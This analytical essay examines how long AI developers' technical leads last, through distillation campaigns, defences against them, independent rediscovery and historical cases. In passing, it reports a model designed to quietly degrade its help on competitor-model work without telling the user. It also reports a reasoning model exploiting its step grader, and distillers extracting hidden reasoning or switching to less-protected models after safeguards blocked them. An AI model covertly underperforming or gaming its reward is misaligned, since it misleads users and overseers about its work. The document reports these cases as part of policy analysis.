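OpenAI made a similar accusation at the end of September. Its report *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes attempts since early July to extract its models' hidden reasoning, and links part of the campaign to people associated with Moonshot. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, notes that OpenAI offered no hard evidence for the link.

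### How the accused have responded

Alibaba hadn't answered a request for comment when the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times covered the June accusation in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026). The article instead quotes Tian Feng, a former head of SenseTime's research institute, who called the accusations an attempt to "kick away the ladder". Tian correctly pointed out that the whole industry uses distillation, but his reply doesn't address Anthropic's complaint about fake accounts and unauthorised copying. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) reports that the Chinese government has threatened countermeasures if the United States tries to constrain Chinese models.

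SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* acknowledges that outsiders can't check Anthropic's counts. Anthropic also has an interest in the matter, because it uses these cases to campaign for export controls on chips. Still, three American companies have reported the same practice, and CNAS cites a researcher at Fudan University in Shanghai who urged Chinese AI companies to stop relying on shortcuts. It seems very likely that large-scale distillation took place, even if some of the attributions are wrong.

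### How much distillation has helped

American officials and independent experts disagree about how important distillation is. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) calls it the core of these companies' development strategy. Toner thinks it is unlikely to be the main reason they keep up, and says several other factors matter at least as much, including real innovation by Chinese engineers.

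The agencies infer the importance of distillation largely from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. These show that the companies think distillation is worth the effort, but not how much it improved their models. The advisory lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but both were released later.

A proper test of distillation's effect would be to train the same Chinese model twice, with and without the distilled data. CNAS explains that outsiders have neither the model nor the data, and that the training runs would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Benchmark scores can't settle the question either. SCSP reports that the gap between the best American and Chinese models on the Epoch Capabilities Index grew from about 3 points in January 2025 to about 9 that November. The agencies say distillation was already under way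 during that period.

Toner's view seems better supported, but it dates from April, when Anthropic had reported 16 million exchanges. By September the figure for the five companies in the table was about 190 million, so distillation may have become more important.

### Defences

Developers now hide most of their models' reasoning, look for suspicious patterns across accounts and ban the accounts they catch. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026) cites early evidence that new methods have cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99%. According to O'Shei, OpenAI reported in November that, in its own tests, attempts to extract hidden reasoning succeeded 54% of the time with GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% with GPT-6.2 Astra.

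Even a 99% cut in exchanges could leave a distiller with plenty of data. CNAS quotes Lambert's estimate that the 16 million exchanges in Anthropic's first disclosure contained 150 to 400 billion tokens, or roughly 9,000 to 25,000 each. If Alibaba's 151 million exchanges were of similar length, 1% of them would still contain 14 to 38 billion tokens. Epoch AI estimates that distilling R1 requires around 4 billion. Reducing the quality of distillers' data by hiding the reasoning may therefore matter more than reducing the quantity.

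Distillers can also move to a less protected model. Anthropic says Zhipu tried to copy Claude Fable's cybersecurity skills, gave up because of the model's safeguards, and switched to the older Opus 4.6 and another American company's best model. A leader with a unique ability would have an advantage against distillers, because they couldn't get that ability from anyone else.

Some routes for collecting a model's outputs are outside the developer's control. People who use Claude through a reseller may not know that the reseller is keeping their conversations to sell. Amazon's cloud service promises customers that it won't share their inputs and outputs with model developers, so Anthropic may not see a distillation campaign that runs through Amazon.

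The defences also make the service worse for honest customers. O'Shei argues that people who run AI agents need to see the reasoning, because it is often the first sign that an agent is going wrong. The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend subtly altering the answers to suspected distillers, but a legitimate customer flagged by mistake would get worse answers without knowing why.

Shayne Longpre, an AI policy researcher at MIT, doubts that anyone can prevent distillation entirely and calls it "an unavoidable problem" in Fast Company Middle East's *New AI models are losing their edge almost immediately*. But OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, thinks technology can solve it, according to Semafor's *OpenAI’s Brockman says distillation is a technical problem* (2026).

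### Government action

In an April 2026 memorandum on distillation, the White House promised to share information with American companies and hold foreign distillers accountable. The day before, the House Foreign Affairs Committee had unanimously approved a bill to identify and punish them, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. By July officials were threatening sanctions on Chinese companies, Semafor reports. The security agencies' September advisory to companies imposes no penalties.

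Existing export law is poorly suited to stopping distillation. CNAS explains that the Commerce Department doesn't treat access to a model over the internet as a controlled export, so American providers might still be able to serve a company on the department's trade blacklist. CNAS still recommends blacklisting the foreign resellers that distillers use, but it also wants the president to use emergency powers to ban American companies from serving designated foreign firms.

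OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have begun sharing information about distillation, according to Built In's *America’s Biggest AI Players Are Teaming Up to Block Chinese Model Theft*. Uncertainty about antitrust and privacy law slows this sharing, and CNAS recommends official guidance on what the companies may share.

### Using the leader's model to build its successor

A follower can also use the leader's model to do AI research. The economist Parker Whitfill has therefore questioned whether a leader could keep its advantage once AI systems build their own successors. Suppose OpenAI trains GPT-6, which trains GPT-7, which trains GPT-8. A follower could then use GPT-8 to train GPT-9 and take the lead without paying for the research behind GPT-7 or GPT-8.

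Followers already do a limited version of this. Anthropic says that SenseTime used Claude to write its distillation software and monitor training runs, and that Alibaba used Claude to build reinforcement learning environments.

But GPT-8 alone wouldn't put the follower ahead. OpenAI would have had GPT-8 first and could combine it with methods it had never published. The follower would also need enough chips to train GPT-9. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Whitfill's argument is therefore strongest for a follower with about as much compute as the leader, such as another large American laboratory.

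Whitfill also asked how a developer could stop its model from helping competitors, by legal or technical means. Anthropic's terms already forbid customers from using Claude to develop competing models, and in June 2026 it tried to build this restriction into the model. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, quotes Anthropic's explanation that Claude Fable 5 would become less effective at such work without notice to the user. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Fortune (2026) reported that AI researchers objected strongly, and a headline from the French site Begeek suggests that Anthropic backed down. Such a restriction is also hard to limit to the development of competing models, because much of that work is ordinary programming.

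The leader could instead keep its best model for internal use and sell weaker or more specialised ones. As of September, Anthropic had seen no attempts to distil Mythos 5, which the public can't use. The leader could also limit how much each customer uses the model, which would hurt a competitor running thousands of AI researchers more than most businesses. Both options would reduce revenue, and a rival with a similar model could take the customers, but that risk would be smaller for a company whose architecture had put it well ahead.

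If the developer did release the model, a follower could use it to search for better architectures. The model wouldn't need information about its own design to do this well. According to Anthropic, Alibaba has already used Claude in its research on model architectures.

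## Independent rediscovery

Even if a developer keeps its architecture completely secret, another developer could invent the same architecture or one that does the same job. The first developer may never learn that it has lost its lead.

### Why several people make the same invention

Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz independently developed calculus, and Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed patent papers for the telephone at nearly the same time. By 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas had listed about 150 such cases. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, Merton (1963) argued that once the necessary knowledge and tools exist and enough people are working on a problem, a solution becomes very likely, and more than one person may find it.

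AI developers share all of these conditions. They start from the same published ideas, as Google did when it built the transformer around attention, which Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio had described in 2014. They use similar chips and software, so the same operations run fast for everyone. They run into the same problems, such as how much computation attention needs on long documents.

Merton argued that every discovery is potentially a multiple one, even if only one person is known for it. The historian Brooke summarises this as the view that if the sole discoverer had not got there first, others would have made the same discovery. For example, Henry Cavendish, an eighteenth-century scientist, left much of his work unpublished. *Classics in Historiography of Science* recounts Merton's point that other scientists later made many of the same discoveries without knowing about his.

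This claim is hard to refute, because publication usually ends the search before anyone can find out whether a second discoverer was coming. *Some Comments on Multiple Discovery in Mathematics* (2014) notes that Merton himself called it an "apparently incorrigible hypothesis". The historical record is also biased in its favour. Historians know about Cavendish's secrets because his papers survived. If a company found a method and never disclosed it, and nobody found it again, the method would not appear on any list of discoveries. Merton also acknowledged that we usually don't know how many people worked on a problem and failed.

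### How often it happens

Attempts to count how often researchers independently make the same discovery give surprisingly low figures. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* describes a 1966 survey of 1,947 academic scientists, of whom 1.2% said somebody had already beaten them to the result of their current project. If they were halfway through on average, the risk of being beaten over a whole project was about 2.5%. In structural biology, where researchers submit nearly every protein model to a database before publication, more than one team had independently worked on 2.9% of the proteins.

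If the chance that somebody else publishes an idea is 2% to 3% a year, the chance that nobody does so in 20 years is 54% to 67% (0.97²⁰ to 0.98²⁰). Most secrets of that kind would therefore last more than 20 years.

But most papers are not very important, and important problems attract far more people. The most popular group of related proteins received almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group. With a 10% annual chance of rediscovery, 88% of ideas would be rediscovered within 20 years. Clancy concludes that ideas people expect to matter probably have several potential discoverers, whereas ideas whose importance becomes clear only later may have none.

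Many groups are looking for a replacement for attention that needs less compute, because it would obviously be valuable. Far fewer may be looking for an unusual architectural change that does nothing in small models and helps only in very large training runs.

Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, studied 12,564 influential papers and treated them as versions of the same breakthrough if later papers cited them in place of the same earlier work. Most breakthroughs had few versions, but a few had many. This contradicts Merton's Poisson model, in which every discovery has the same expected number of discoverers and the actual numbers differ only by chance. The unevenness matters for secrets because it suggests that some breakthroughs are more likely than others to be rediscovered independently.

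If the number of other discoverers per secret follows a Poisson distribution with a mean of one, the chance that a secret has none is e⁻¹, or 37%. If instead the mean is 0.1 for half of all secrets and 1.9 for the other half, the overall mean is still one, but 53% of secrets have no other discoverer. Well-known multiple discoveries are therefore weak evidence about whether others will find a secret in a neglected area.

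The citation method is also better at finding similar work than independent work. One of the study's examples is the double-helix model of DNA, which it credits to Franklin and Gosling as well as Watson and Crick. But Watson and Crick had seen some of Franklin's results.

Long separations between groups of scientists test this more directly. During the Cold War, Soviet and American mathematicians worked partly in isolation. Clancy gives the example of Persi Diaconis, a Harvard mathematician who had been stuck on a problem for 20 years when he asked a Soviet colleague for help around 1990. Soviet scientists had done a lot of work on such problems. Even a large and talented community can miss useful ideas for decades if its members are interested in other things.

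### How other companies reproduced o1

OpenAI's o1 is the best-documented case of independent rediscovery in AI. The secret was a training method rather than an architecture. OpenAI tried to protect it, but other companies reproduced it and explained how they did so.

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs*, published on 12 September 2024, disclosed the basic idea behind o1, a model trained with large-scale reinforcement learning to write out a long chain of thought before answering. The announcement included a few full examples and showed that accuracy rose with more training and more time spent reasoning. On the AIME mathematics competition, o1 solved 74% of problems on its first attempt, compared with 12% for GPT-4o.

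OpenAI didn't explain how it rewarded o1, which learning algorithm it used or what problems it trained the model on. It also showed customers only a summary of the model's reasoning, partly for "competitive advantage". In *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, Willison took this to mean OpenAI didn't want competitors to train on the reasoning.

DeepSeek released a preview of its reasoning model R1 in November 2024, about ten weeks after OpenAI's o1. It released the full model on 20 January 2025, a little over four months after o1. The blogger morluto points out that another Chinese company, Moonshot, released its reasoning model Kimi k1.5 on the same day.

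#### What the reproducers tried

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe a simple training method in *DeepSeek-R1*. They began with DeepSeek-V3's base model, which had only been pretrained, and gave it problems whose answers a program could check. The model wrote 16 solutions to each problem. The program rewarded correct final answers and the required format, but not good reasoning along the way.

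The learning algorithm, GRPO, scores each solution against the others for the same problem:

score = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of rewards

Suppose 4 of the 16 solutions are correct, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so a correct solution scores about 1.7 and a wrong one about −0.6. Training makes the model more likely to write solutions like the correct ones. Over 10,400 training steps, its accuracy on AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. It also learned to write much longer solutions and to go back over its own work without being shown examples.

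The team had also tried methods that seemed more sophisticated. One was to reward each step of the reasoning, which OpenAI researchers had recommended in a 2023 paper. Guo and colleagues found it hard to define a step or judge whether it was right, and the model learned to exploit the system that graded it. Another was tree search, which had worked well for the game of Go, but text has far too many possible continuations. Moonshot also avoided both, so the two companies arrived at much the same simple method.

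The method's success also depended on model size. Early experiments on models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters failed because the models repeated themselves instead of reasoning better. The method began to work at 32 billion parameters or more. A group that could run only small experiments might easily have concluded that the idea was wrong.

#### What they already had

Much of the method was public before o1. Google researchers showed in 2022 that models do better if they write out their reasoning. STaR, published the same year, trained a model on its own reasoning whenever that reasoning led to a correct answer. DeepSeek published GRPO in early 2024. The main thing not yet public was that a simple reward would be enough if the base model was good and the training run was long.

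DeepSeek may also have had help from OpenAI's models. Nolan (2025), in *DeepSeek used OpenAI’s model to train its competitor using ‘distillation’*, reports that David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused DeepSeek of using them. At the time, neither Sacks nor OpenAI had disclosed specific evidence, according to AP News' *Did DeepSeek copy ChatGPT to make new AI chatbot?* (2025). Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the web pages in V3's training data included many answers written by OpenAI's models, but say they didn't add such text on purpose.

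Distillation probably explains only a small part of R1's improvement in reasoning. OpenAI hid o1's raw reasoning, and GPT-4o had no comparable skill to copy. The version of R1 that scored 77.9% on AIME learned by reinforcement learning alone. The final version also trained on prepared examples of reasoning but scored only two points higher.

DeepSeek also applied the method to an Alibaba mathematics model with 7 billion parameters, released in August 2024, before o1's outputs were available to anyone outside OpenAI. Its AIME score reached 22%, compared with 9% for GPT-4o. The method can therefore work without any text from o1. (It also worked on a small model in this case, probably because Alibaba had already specialised the model in mathematics.)

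#### How independent it was

The experiment doesn't show that DeepSeek would have tried the method without OpenAI's announcement. The paper is unclear about whether the experiment took place before o1's release or only used a model from before it. If DeepSeek was already getting these results in August 2024, it had found the method independently. Otherwise it had a very useful hint, because OpenAI had announced that reinforcement learning on chains of thought worked at scale.

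The timing suggests that OpenAI's announcement of o1 helped competitors build similar models. None released one during the ten months OpenAI kept o1 secret, but two did within about four months of the announcement. Epoch AI gives a similar example from biology, in which a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2 within seven months, despite limited public information.

Four months is therefore a poor estimate of how long a company could keep a method secret if it never announced the method or used it in a public product. The ten quiet months before o1's release are a better guide, but only a minimum.

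Coming second probably also took less compute. Epoch AI estimates that training R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations and guesses that o1 took ten times as many, though it calls the o1 figure speculative.

### Different laboratories, similar architectures

Developers also converge on similar architectures. Standard attention lets a model look up any earlier token exactly, but the model must store more as the text gets longer. Linear recurrence, a relative of the older LSTM, compresses the text into a memory of fixed size, so long texts take much less computation, but the model may lose details such as a name or a number. A hybrid architecture uses recurrence in most layers and full attention in a few, so that the model can still look up exact details.

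At least five companies have released large hybrid models:

| Developer and model | Release | Layers with full attention |
|---|---|---|
| AI21, Jamba | March 2024 | 1 in 8 |
| MiniMax, MiniMax-01 | January 2025 | 1 in 8 |
| Alibaba, Qwen3-Next | September 2025 | 1 in 4 |
| IBM, Granite 4.0 | October 2025 | 1 in 10 |
| Moonshot, Kimi Linear | October 2025 | 1 in 4 |

These companies read one another's papers, so their designs were not fully independent. Alibaba and Moonshot both adapted a published form of recurrence called Gated DeltaNet. But the companies used several different kinds of recurrence for the same purpose. If one company had kept its version secret, its rivals could have got most of the benefit from another kind.

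The convergence is incomplete. MiniMax returned to full attention in its next main model, M2, after finding that its hybrid was weaker at complicated reasoning. Hybrids mainly make processing long texts more efficient, and none of these companies has shown a tenfold saving in training compute. These cases show that laboratories will find similar solutions to a well-known problem, but they are weaker evidence that laboratories would rediscover a breakthrough in a direction nobody else is exploring.

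### Two secrets from cryptography

Cryptography provides better evidence about long-lived secrets, because government agencies kept their discoveries hidden while academics worked on the same subject in the open.

Older ciphers required both sides to share a secret key before they could communicate. In public-key cryptography, anyone can encrypt a message with a published key, but only the holder of the matching private key can read it. James Ellis, of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, showed in 1970 that this was possible in principle, but he had no practical method. Clifford Cocks, a mathematician who had recently joined the agency, heard about the problem in 1973 and solved it in about half an hour. His method relied on two large primes being easy to multiply but hard to recover from their product. His colleague Malcolm Williamson soon found a way for two people to agree on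 a secret key over a line that others could tap.

American academics made all of the same discoveries within a few years, so GCHQ's knowledge had stopped being exclusive two decades before it disclosed its work in 1997.

Differential cryptanalysis stayed secret much longer. To break a cipher this way, an attacker studies many pairs of messages encrypted with a chosen difference between them. Differences that appear more often than they should in the encrypted results reveal information about the key. IBM's researchers knew about the technique by 1974, while they were designing the cipher that became the US Data Encryption Standard (DES), and the National Security Agency apparently knew it already. IBM kept it secret at the agency's request. The Israeli cryptographers Eli Biham and Adi Shamir presented it publicly in 1990.

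| Discovery | Found in secret | Found in public | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idea of public-key cryptography | Ellis, 1970 | Diffie and Hellman, 1976 | 6 years |
| Encryption with large primes | Cocks, 1973 | Rivest, Shamir and Adleman, 1977 | 4 years |
| Key agreement over an open line | Williamson, 1974 | Diffie and Hellman, 1976 | 2 years |
| Differential cryptanalysis | IBM, by 1974 | Biham and Shamir, 1990 | 16 years |

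#### Why one secret lasted 16 years

The growth of computer networks made it obvious that people would need to exchange keys with strangers, so academics were looking for a solution. By contrast, nobody outside the agencies and IBM knew that a general way of attacking ciphers like DES existed. Few academics studied how to break ciphers in the 1970s, and many of the people who could have taught the subject worked for the agencies.

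IBM had chosen the substitution tables inside DES to resist differential cryptanalysis. The published tables were therefore a clue to the secret, but the reasons for choosing them were not public, and some academics suspected instead that the NSA had used the tables to hide a weakness. When Biham and Shamir tried the technique on DES, they found that the cipher resisted it unusually well and that even small changes to the tables could make the cipher much weaker.

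The NSA and IBM had little reason to disclose the technique, either. The NSA could use it without selling anything, and its staff faced criminal penalties for talking. IBM could sell a stronger cipher without explaining why it was strong. Don Coppersmith, one of the cipher's designers, confirmed the story in 1994, after the technique had become public. If nobody had rediscovered it, historians might still not know that it existed, and Merton's evidence leaves out discoveries that stayed hidden in this way.

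A secret AI architecture would have some of the same protection, especially if it left few traces in the model's behaviour. But thousands of well-paid researchers are looking for better architectures, whereas very few people outside government were trying to break ciphers. Releasing a much better model would also make competitors search harder. A 16-year lead therefore seems very unlikely, and even the two to six years for public-key methods is probably too long an estimate.

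### Automated research

For a decade, researchers have used computers to search for architectures. In 2016 Google's Barret Zoph and Quoc Le used a neural network to design other networks and trained 12,800 of them. The best of these recognised small images about as well as the leading human-designed networks. In 2021 another Google search produced Primer, a transformer variant that cut training compute fourfold at about 500 million parameters. Most of the gain came from two small changes.

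These programs searched among options that people had chosen for them. An AI agent can search much more widely because it can read papers, suggest a new kind of operation, write the code and interpret the results. Suppose a leader's rivals together run 100 serious architecture tests a year, and each test has a 1 in 200 chance of finding the leader's design or an equivalent. The rivals would then take two years on average to find one. If agents tripled the number of useful tests, the average would fall to eight months. If only the leader had such agents, the rivals' average would stay at two years, and the leader would make more discoveries in the meantime.

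AI agents might especially threaten secrets that last because nobody thinks they are worth looking for. A human team has to choose a few promising ideas, but agents could test many unpromising ones using few resources. Laboratories that use similar models may also get similar suggestions, which would make duplicate discoveries more common. However, tests on small models would miss a design that helps only at scale, just as DeepSeek's first small experiments missed the benefit of reinforcement learning.

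#### Who is likely to rediscover it

Agents still need chips to run their experiments, and AI laboratories spend most of their compute on experiments rather than final training runs. Epoch AI argues that developers with a lot of compute find most of the important innovations, partly because they can test more ideas at scale and pay for the best researchers. Its examples are scaling laws, reasoning models and modern language models based on the transformer, all of which it credits to Google and OpenAI.

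Epoch AI doesn't expect companies with little compute to innovate faster than those with more, though it considers two reasons they might. A shortage of chips gives a company a strong reason to look for more efficient methods, such as DeepSeek's compressed attention and GRPO. A large company may also avoid risky designs, because a failed training run costs it more. Epoch AI adds that companies with more compute can run more AI researchers, which could widen the gap.

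The list of past innovations is slightly biased, because an idea from a small group often becomes famous only after a large company scales it up. But the argument is convincing for designs whose benefit appears only at scale, since few companies have enough compute to test them. If the leader had far more compute than anyone else, as well as the best agents, there might be no other company able to test them.

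A reasonable guess is that, without widespread automation, rivals of similar size would take two years on average to rediscover an unannounced architecture. That is longer than the ten months in which nobody publicly matched o1, and at the short end of the time it took to rediscover public-key methods. With 100 insiders, the estimated average time until an employee leaked the secret was about seven months. Including the risk of rediscovery shortens the average time until rivals have the secret only to about five and a half months.

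If a company told only ten people its secret, leaks alone would take six years on average to expose it, and rediscovery would shorten that average to 18 months. If AI agents reduced the time to rediscovery to eight months for every rival, even this company would keep its secret for only about seven months.

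## How long leads have lasted in practice

A company can lose a secret architecture through theft or departing employees, or because rivals infer it or rediscover it on their own. It faces all four risks at once, so it will usually lose the secret sooner than an estimate based on any one of them suggests.

Suppose 40 people know the design. If 5% of them join a leading rival each year and one in three of those passes the design on, the first leak comes after 18 months on average. Rediscovery takes 24 months, as before. The figures for inference and theft are guesses. Publication is left out because the company controls it, and distillation is left out because it copies a model's abilities without its architecture.

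| Route | Average time to loss | Rate per month |
|---|---|---|
| Staff movement | 18 months | 5.6% |
| Independent rediscovery | 24 months | 4.2% |
| Inference from behaviour | 30 months | 3.3% |
| Theft | 36 months | 2.8% |
| Whichever comes first | 6.3 months | 15.8% |

The calculation treats each route's chance of success as the same every month. The monthly rates then add up to 0.158, so the average time to the first loss is 1/0.158, or 6.3 months. Half of such secrets would be lost within 4.4 months. About 15% would last a year and 2% would last two.

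Blocking one route by which secrets spread would lengthen the average lead surprisingly little. Perfect protection against theft would raise it from 6.3 months to 7.7, and if no employee ever passed anything on, it would be 9.7 months.

A rival would still need five or six months to test the design and train a model with it, so the owner would have the architecture to itself for about a year. That roughly matches what happened with o1, since DeepSeek released R1 about 14 months after OpenAI had the method.

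The routes aren't independent, though. Strict secrecy slows both theft and leaks by staff, and if the company also keeps its model in-house, outsiders take longer to infer the secret from it. Suppose those three routes take three times as long on average at a strict company and a third as long at a careless one, while rediscovery still takes 24 months for both. The strict company keeps its secret for 12.4 months on average and the careless one for 2.6. If half of all companies are strict, the overall average is 7.5 months, not far from the original 6.3, but the share of secrets that last at least two years rises from 2% to 7%.

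One way of losing a lead can also speed up another, as when a hint from a departing engineer makes rediscovery easier. The risk is probably low while a company is quietly testing a design and much higher once it announces what the design can do.

### Open and Chinese models

Researchers can measure how long followers take to match a leader's models, but they can't directly measure how long secret architectures last. These lags depend on compute, data and skill as well as secrets. Still, if followers match a model within four months, any secret behind it either got out or had a substitute.

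Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models were on average four months behind the best closed ones between January and May 2026, or 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 on the ECI and GPT-5 scores 150. An earlier Epoch AI estimate put the gap at three months and 7 points.

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) used a different index, from the testing company Artificial Analysis. For each open model, he found the first day a publicly available proprietary model scored at least as high. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026 and 93 days behind on 3 December. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, was 177 days behind.

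In *Prediction*, Dborin (2026) had extrapolated the shrinking gap on another Artificial Analysis index and found that it would reach zero on 3 December 2026, the day of Raschka's measurement. He doubted the result because the average gap across 18 separate tests had stayed just under five months. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) warns against using one set of tests for models from different years, because every benchmark reflects the period in which it was made.

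The lag also varies by skill. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts it at six to seven months in cybersecurity. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts it at about 4.4 months, measured by the length of task a model can complete.

Each of these lags is the time between a closed model first reaching a score and an open model matching it. Catching up with today's best closed model could take longer. Epoch AI compares the 8-point gap to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

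The scores published by Epoch AI also give a rough history of the gap between China and the United States. The lag here is the time since an American model first scored at least as high:

| Chinese model | Released | First American model at that level | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | May 2024 | GPT-4, March 2023 | 14 months |
| Qwen2.5-72B | September 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Pro, May 2024 | 4 months |
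| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | o1, December 2024 | 1 month |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | July 2025 | o3, April 2025 | 3 months |
| Kimi K2.6 | April 2026 | Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | 5 months |

A small difference in score can change the estimated lag a lot. Raschka puts R1 130 days behind, about four times the lag on the ECI. R1's ECI score falls between those of the o1 preview from September 2024 and the full o1 from December, and the margin of error includes the preview's score.

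### The closest rivals

OpenAI's lead over Anthropic has been about as short as closed models' lead over open ones. Most ECI scores for recent models are uncertain by two or three points, so coming within a point is probably a fairer test of catching up than matching the score exactly.

| OpenAI model | Until Anthropic came within a point | Until Anthropic matched or passed it |
|---|---|---|
| o1, December 2024 | 2 months | 5 months |
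| o3, April 2025 | 5 months | 7 months |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 4 months | 6 months |
| GPT-5.2, December 2025 | 2 months | 2 months |

By October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra shared first place on the ECI (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Google's Gemini 4 Argon was level with another recent Anthropic model, Claude Fable 5.1.

Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* describes three years in which OpenAI led mostly unchallenged, a period around the start of 2026 when insiders largely agreed that Anthropic was ahead, and a current contest that is too close to call. OpenAI's three years in front were a series of shorter leads, because it kept releasing something new before rivals caught up with its last model. The longest of these leads began with GPT-4.

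### GPT-4

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. The first model from another developer to match its ECI score was Claude 3 Opus, eleven and a half months later. OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, so it had a model of that quality about 18 months before anyone else released one. (The dates are less exact than they look, because GPT-4's score could plausibly be anywhere from 115 to 133.)

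Compute explains most of this lead. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations to train. PaLM, the largest language model Google had described in detail by then, took about 2.5 × 10²⁴, or roughly an eighth as many. If effective compute grows fifteenfold a year, an eightfold advantage equals about nine months of progress. A less than twofold advantage in methods would account for the other two and a half months.

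Later models also suggest that rivals didn't need a secret architecture to catch up. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B passed GPT-4 in July 2024 with a conventional, fully published transformer and nearly twice the compute. DeepSeek-V2 had come within half a point of GPT-4 in May, with about a twentieth of the compute. By then, public methods had more than made up for whatever OpenAI was withholding.

Unconfirmed reports in 2023 said GPT-4 was a mixture of experts, a design Google had already published and used in large language models. If the reports were right, OpenAI's achievement was making a known idea work at a new scale. OpenAI was also willing to pay for the attempt, while Google presumably had enough chips for a training run of that size but hadn't done one.

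Leads have since become much shorter in months, but perhaps not in the progress they represent. Epoch AI found that the best ECI score rose by 14 points a year after the first reasoning models appeared, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. A five-month lead at the faster rate is worth about 5.8 points, the same as an eleven-and-a-half-month lead at the slower rate.

### Google's million-token context

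Google's lead in handling long documents apparently involved a secret architecture. In February 2024 Google announced Gemini 1.5 Pro, which could take in a million tokens at once, compared with 128,000 for GPT-4 Turbo and 200,000 for Claude 2.1. In its technical report, Google credited the longer input to significant architectural changes but didn't explain them.

OpenAI first offered a million-token context window in April 2025, with GPT-4.1, and Anthropic did so that August. By this measure, Google's lead lasted 14 months over OpenAI and 18 months over Anthropic.

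But Anthropic had announced in March 2024 that its Claude 3 models could accept more than a million tokens, though it limited most customers to 200,000. Researchers at Berkeley had also released a small open model with a million-token context in the same week as Google's announcement, using a published method that divides a long text among many chips. So Google's rivals could probably have offered something similar much sooner if they had wanted to.

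They had good reasons to wait. With standard attention, processing a million tokens takes 25 times as much attention computation as processing 200,000, and few customers had documents that long. Google designs its own chips, which may have let it offer the feature more cheaply. Cost still seems to influence prices. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI doubles its input price for requests above 272,000 tokens, while Anthropic charges the same rate at any length.

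It is also easier for a model to accept a million tokens than to use them well. Google's model could find a single fact almost anywhere in a text that long, and it isn't clear when competitors' models became equally reliable. The secret changes may have given Google an advantage in quality or cost for a year or more, but much of the 14-to-18-month gap reflects what other companies chose to sell.

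By January 2025, the Chinese company MiniMax had released a model with a million-token context and published its hybrid design. A public alternative to Google's method therefore existed within eleven months, even if nobody had learned the method itself.

### How long reasoning training took to spread

DeepSeek reproduced the basic idea of o1 within about four months of its announcement, but other companies may have needed much longer to get its full benefit. The blogger nostalgebraist presented this evidence in November 2026 in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*.

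OpenAI's ECI scores began to rise about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, around the time it introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's pace also roughly doubled, but not until late 2025. Each company has sped up this way only once, and nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic's acceleration was the same one OpenAI had about a year earlier, and that it came as Anthropic learned to do reasoning training on a large scale.

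METR tentatively estimates that AI assistance with research accounts for about 80% of Anthropic's current acceleration, according to Lorica (2026) in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*.

The dates don't fit a simple version of the late-arrival theory. Anthropic released its first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, only five months after o1's preview. It therefore had reasoning models for the last eight months of METR's comparison period, which Mowshowitz gives as March 2024 to October 2025. If the theory is right, Anthropic got the method quickly and then spent most of a year learning to use it well.

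Scores that Anthropic released in December from its own capability index, the AECI, support this. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) compares them with each model's pretraining loss. GPT-4o and OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, had about the same loss, but o1 scored 15.5 points higher. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's first reasoning model, scored only 7 points higher than its predecessor, also at about the same loss. It seems to have gained less than half as much from the later stages of training as o1 did.

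The two explanations also differ on which skills should improve. Reinforcement learning should mostly help with the kinds of task that companies train on, while faster research should help more widely. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found a clear acceleration on three of its four measures, all three dominated by mathematics and programming. It found none on the fourth, a set of unusual machine learning problems that models had only five attempts to solve, without outside tools. This slightly favours the reinforcement learning explanation, though the analysis dates from April and had little early data for the fourth measure.

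AI assistance was probably too weak in late 2025 to have doubled Anthropic's pace. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that AI made research engineering about 1.4 times as fast at the start of 2026 and 1.6 times as fast by spring. Overall progress would have sped up less, because research also needs chips and good ideas. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, likewise doubts that researchers' productivity rose enough to cause a large acceleration. METR itself thinks other factors mattered more than AI assistance in late 2025, so it disagrees with nostalgebraist mainly about what happened afterwards.

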